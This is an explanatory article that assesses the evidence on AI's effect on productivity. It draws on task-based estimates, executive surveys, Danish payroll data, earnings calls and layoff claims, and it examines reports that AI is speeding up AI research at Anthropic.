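A worker who did the same amount of every task and finished early would also gain 19 percent (1 ÷ 0.84). The higher figures hold only if there is a use for much more of the work that AI speeds up. Allowing for failures as well as an elasticity of 0.5 reduces Anthropic's estimate to 0.8 points for the app and 0.6 points for business software.

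The estimate depends even more on which tasks are counted. The January report used a million conversations instead of 100,000, and so picked up many rare tasks. Anthropic counted only tasks that made up at least 0.02 percent of the sample, and chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points. The larger sample therefore doesn't independently confirm the original estimate.

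Claude's estimates of time are rough too. On 1,000 software jobs, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, but it tests only Claude's ability to estimate how long work takes without AI. A transcript also doesn't show the time someone spends afterwards checking or rewriting the result.

Matching conversations to occupations is another source of error. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with a survey of which tasks workers use AI for. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. The software that sorts chats usually can't see the user's job, so it puts too many into generic categories. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to the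 occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. Chats about a lawyer's contract and a scientist's paper can both be put in that category, and an estimate that weights tasks by occupation will then value the time saved at the wrong wages.

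## What firms report and what their records show

Task-based estimates have to assume what firms do with the time AI saves. Economists can avoid some of those assumptions by surveying executives or checking payroll records. Executives know whether sales rose and how many people they hired. But they know no better than economists what would have happened without AI, and many have a reason to sound optimistic.

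### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their own firms over the past three years and the effects they expected over the next three. The answers date from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. More than 80 percent of firms reported no past effect on employment or productivity, though the share is nine in ten in another version of the paper's abstract.

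The average effect could still be above zero. If a tenth of firms had gained 5 percent and the rest nothing, the average gain would be 0.5 percent, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain would be a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, with about half of it coming from employing fewer people. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

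Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found larger effects in a survey of 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get an implied change in revenue per worker. They also asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The table gives average answers in percent, with the implied figures calculated from the first two columns. Large firms have at least 500 workers.

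| | Revenue | Employment | Implied gain per worker | Reported gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms, 2025 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 1.67 |
| Large firms, 2025 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| Small firms, expected 2026 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 1.74 | 2.97 |
| Large firms, expected 2026 | 1.83 | −0.70 | 2.53 | 3.06 |

Across all firms, the implied gain was 0.6 percent in 2025, and executives expected 1.8 percent in 2026. That one-year forecast is higher than the 1.4 percent that executives in the four-country survey expected over three years.

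The higher forecast is hard to reconcile with the national figures. Output per hour grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI had contributed 1.8 points of that, everything else would have contributed only 0.6, compared with about 1.5 points a year in the 2010s.

The spending figures are another reason for doubt. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026. If such a firm takes in $200,000 per employee, a 1.74 percent gain is worth about $3,500 in revenue, roughly ten times the spending. A cheap new tool might pay off that well, especially since the $357 leaves out the time staff spend learning to use it. But if such returns were typical, firms would have good reason to spend far more.

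### Why executives see more than their sales show

In 2025 the reported gains were two to three times the implied ones. Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. Staff may finish tasks sooner while the firm is still experimenting and reorganising, so the extra sales come later, as in a productivity J-curve. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied by the executives' forecasts for 2026, which is consistent with revenue lagging by a year.

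That match is weak evidence, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. An executive who overestimates what AI has done for the staff will probably also overestimate what it will do for next year's sales. Revenue in the 2026 accounts would be a better test.

Optimism among finance executives is therefore a serious alternative explanation. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and executives, who are less directly involved in the work, could make a similar mistake.

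The survey's answer options may add to the gap. Executives chose from ranges, and Baslandze and colleagues counted the smallest increase, 1 to 5 percent, as 3 percent and "little to no change" as zero. The average would be 0.6 percent if a fifth of firms chose the smallest increase and the rest chose no change. An average of 1.67 percent would require more than half to choose the smallest increase. Executives may be more willing to choose "increased somewhat" for output per worker, which few firms measure, than for revenue, which all of them measure. Baslandze and colleagues report similar results with other ways of converting the ranges into numbers, but no conversion can distinguish between effects smaller than 1 percent.

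Firms may also pass their savings on to customers. Suppose ten translators produce 1,000 pages a week at $50 a page. AI lets them produce 1,100 pages, but competitors use the same tool, so the price falls to $45.45 and the agency still takes in about $50,000. Its finance chief can truthfully report 10 percent more output per worker and no change in revenue, and the 10 percent figure is the correct measure of the productivity gain in this case.

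Revenue can also exaggerate the national gain. In 2025, implied gains were about 0.8 points larger at firms that considered developing or improving products an important reason for investing in AI, and larger by about the same amount at firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Baslandze and colleagues found no such link for firms that wanted to reduce labour costs. Some of the new customers probably came from rivals, so adding up firms' reported gains would count sales that only moved between firms.

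### Pay and hours in Denmark

Payroll records don't depend on anyone's impression of AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, journalists, programmers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The study linked their answers to monthly tax records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared.

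They compared changes over time between people who used chatbots and people who didn't, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = growth in users' pay − growth in non-users' pay

If pay rose 8 percent for users after November 2022 and 7.5 percent for non-users, the estimated effect would be about 0.5 percent. The actual estimates for pay and hours were all close to zero, and precise enough to exclude an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large benefits. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

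Workers reported saving an average of about 3 percent of their working hours in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The 2026 version of the study reports that at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 19 percent of workers saved more than an hour a day.

If a saving of 3 percent had gone entirely into higher pay or shorter hours, it would have appeared in the tax records. Instead, 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. Whether productivity rose depends on what those tasks produced. Some exist only because of AI, and about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks were quality review, ethics and compliance. Many teachers reported new work detecting AI-written homework, which takes time without teaching students more. Even among teachers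 who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work because of AI.

The Danish study measured pay and hours, not output, though people often cite it as evidence that AI hasn't raised productivity. If a worker produces 3 percent more in the same hours for the same pay, productivity has risen, but the study would show no effect because the gain goes to the employer or its customers. Employers may also pay everyone in an occupation the going rate, and comparing workers who use AI with those who don't would then miss any rise in pay that both groups received. Humlum and Vestergaard had data on firms' revenue only up to 2022, so they could not test productivity directly.

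The study's conclusion has changed more than its results. The 2025 version ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent, as FlowingData (2025) reported. The 2026 version rules out only those above 2 percent, which is a weaker finding, but the estimates still centre on zero. The earlier version stressed how small the economic effects were, while the later one argues that AI is changing work before it affects pay or hours, and gives more weight to people who moved to new occupations. Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and pay grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers. These users were too few to affect the average, and people often change jobs for better pay, so the 12 points can't all be attributed to AI.

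Both versions describe chatbots as people used them up to 2024. AI agents that carry out whole projects came into wide use later.

### Firms that were already ahead

A study that compares AI adopters with other firms must account for the possibility that better firms adopt first. In the Danish data, a firm twice as productive as another was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage its staff to use chatbots.

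Suppose adopters were 10 percent more productive than other firms before AI and are 13 percent more productive two years after adopting it. Comparing the two groups today would attribute the full 13 percent to AI. Measuring how much the gap grew would attribute 3 points to it, but 2 of those would have come anyway if adopters had already been pulling ahead by 1 point a year.

Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this last problem and found that adopters and non-adopters had been on similar paths before ChatGPT. They also repeated the analysis using only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, since ambitious workers can choose to use AI but usually don't set their employer's rules. Within an occupation, observable firm characteristics explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in which firms encouraged chatbots. A large bias from firm size, age or past productivity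 is therefore unlikely, but good management could still bias the results because tax records don't contain it.

The bias can also make AI look less useful. When an employer encourages everyone to use a chatbot, the new users tend to be people who expected to gain least from it. The average benefit per user can then fall even though the policy helped.

Studies that measure productivity itself handle selection less well, because firms choose how much to invest. One check is timing. Babina, He and Jiang found that companies that invested in AI pulled ahead after 2018 but not in the previous decade. If the recent gains came only from well-run companies investing more, those companies should have pulled ahead in the earlier decade too. The timing therefore makes AI a more likely cause, though the companies that invested after 2018 may differ from those that invested earlier.

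Another check is whether firms that use more AI gain more. Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that invested in AI than at firms that didn't, but only modestly larger gains at firms that spent more. Selection could produce this pattern if investing in AI is mainly a sign that a firm was already good, but so could a real effect if a basic subscription provides most of the benefit.

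Results differ partly because researchers use "AI adoption" to mean different things. In her review, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Babina separates companies that invent AI from those that use it, and companies that build AI skills in-house from those that buy them. The job records in her study mostly capture firms that build the skills in-house, while the Danish survey captures anyone who has tried a chatbot at work, so the gains in her study and the lack of any effect in the Danish one could both be real.

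### What executives tell investors

Listed companies discuss their results with investors every quarter, and these earnings calls go back much further than any survey about AI. Economists at the St. Louis Fed collected about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025. They searched for words such as "productive" and "efficiency", then used an AI model to classify each sentence in context by whether it was about AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future.

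By the end of 2025, about 15 percent of the sentences on productivity mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95 percent of the sentences that mentioned AI were about the future, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. These shares imply that executives described a past or current effect of AI in less than 1 percent of all sentences on productivity (0.15 × 0.05). About 21 percent (0.85 × 0.25) were about past or current productivity and didn't mention AI.

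Executives want to impress investors on these calls, so they would probably mention large gains from AI if they had them. The share of AI sentences about the future was also much the same in 2025 as in 2023, although firms had had two more years to get results. But AI came up far more often in 2025, so the number of claims about actual results grew while their share stayed at 5 percent. A rise in that share would be a better sign of real gains.

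Sentences about AI described productivity as rising 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the rest. The St. Louis Fed economists cite research by Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li, who found that by 2025 investment was growing substantially faster at companies that spoke positively about AI. The largest technology companies did much of that investing, so the spending is better evidence of what companies expect than of what their customers have gained.

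### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies that announce job cuts have a reason to credit AI. It makes them look modern, whereas blaming weak sales or earlier over-hiring reflects badly on their managers. Outsiders usually can't check the explanation. Amazon confirmed about 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 while it was expanding its investment in AI, and the trade publication People Matters notes that a direct link between the two is often hard to establish in such cases.

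The executives' survey answers suggest AI caused few job losses before 2026. Large firms told Baslandze and colleagues that AI had reduced their employment by 0.01 percent in 2025, equivalent to 10 jobs at a company with 100,000 workers. Half of all firms said AI would not replace any roles. These executives had less reason to present cuts as progress than a chief executive speaking to investors. If their answers are roughly right, most of the layoffs companies attributed to AI in 2025 had other causes.

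The same firms expected AI to cut more jobs in 2026. Large firms forecast a reduction of 0.7 percent, or 700 jobs at the company with 100,000 workers. Scaled up to the whole economy, the forecasts imply a loss of about 500,000 jobs, which is less than 0.4 percent of employment, with a plausible range from 260,000 to 740,000. The larger forecasts make an announcement of AI job cuts easier to believe in 2026 than in 2025, but the expected losses are still too small to make it convincing by itself.

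Danish records provide a more direct test for young workers. In Denmark, as in American payroll data, employment of people early in their careers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. The decline is therefore more likely to have come from something that affected both kinds of workplace than from chatbots replacing beginners at firms that adopted them. AI could still have contributed if firms stopped hiring because they expected to adopt AI tools later, or if they lost business to rivals that already used them.

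When a company gives the wrong reason for layoffs, analysts can misjudge AI's effect on productivity. Suppose a company with 1,000 workers and $200 million in sales drops an unprofitable contract that brought in $10 million and dismisses 100 people. Sales per worker rise from $200,000 to about $211,000, or 5.6 percent. If managers say AI made the cuts possible, an analyst may record the 5.6 percent as a gain from AI. Conversely, a company that fears criticism from staff or politicians may cut jobs because of AI and give another reason.

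Companies also support their claims with counts of what AI has done, which can be accurate but misleading. According to People Matters, the payments company Klarna disclosed that its AI assistant handled 69 percent of customer service chats in the year to June 2025. If each of those chats would have taken a person 5 minutes and each of the remaining 31 percent took 20 minutes, AI did only about 36 percent of the work (345 of 965 minutes per 100 chats).

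### From lines of code to economic output

The largest such counts come from AI companies. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The headline of a Brazilian news report, TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), presented this increase in code as a 45-fold increase in productivity.

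Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose code and everything else, such as deciding what to build, contribute equally to the value of the work:

value of work = √(code × everything else)

If the amount of code rises 45-fold and nothing else changes, the value of the work rises 6.7-fold, the square root of 45. Even that holds only if each line is as useful as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same result, and half of what it builds is of little use, the useful code has grown about 11-fold and the value of the work 3.4-fold.

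METR has measured something closer to the code's purpose, which is to build better AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and used an index of benchmark scores to estimate how fast the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

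METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

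Doubling the rate of AI progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires three times as much progress from methods (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and computers matter equally, tripling research output with the same computers requires researchers to work nine times as fast, because output rises with the square root of their speed.

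Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that the real figure may be about ten, since new ideas get harder to find. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her figure assumes that AI caused the doubling and the staff's figure is only an impression.

| Measure at Anthropic | Change |
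|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Speed of researchers' work, according to staff | About 12 times |
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks | About 1.9 times |

A company can also have AI write most of its code without a clear change in the pace of research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Its chief later said in an interview that AI had played a major part in its recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured rate of progress.

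Economic productivity depends on what AI companies and their customers produce per hour of work, and none of the figures in the table measures that. A model that improves twice as fast on benchmarks raises an AI company's output only if customers buy more of it or pay more for it. GDP counts research as investment, but statisticians value most of companies' in-house research at what it costs. If Anthropic's researchers discover ten times as much for the same salaries and computing bills, measured investment hardly changes.

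The direct effect would be small even if statisticians measured it perfectly. Suppose American AI companies employ 20,000 engineers and researchers, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. The gain equals 180,000 extra workers, or about 0.1 percent of a workforce of 160 million. These workers produce more than average, so the effect on output could be several times larger. But most of any national gain would still have to come from the firms that use the models.
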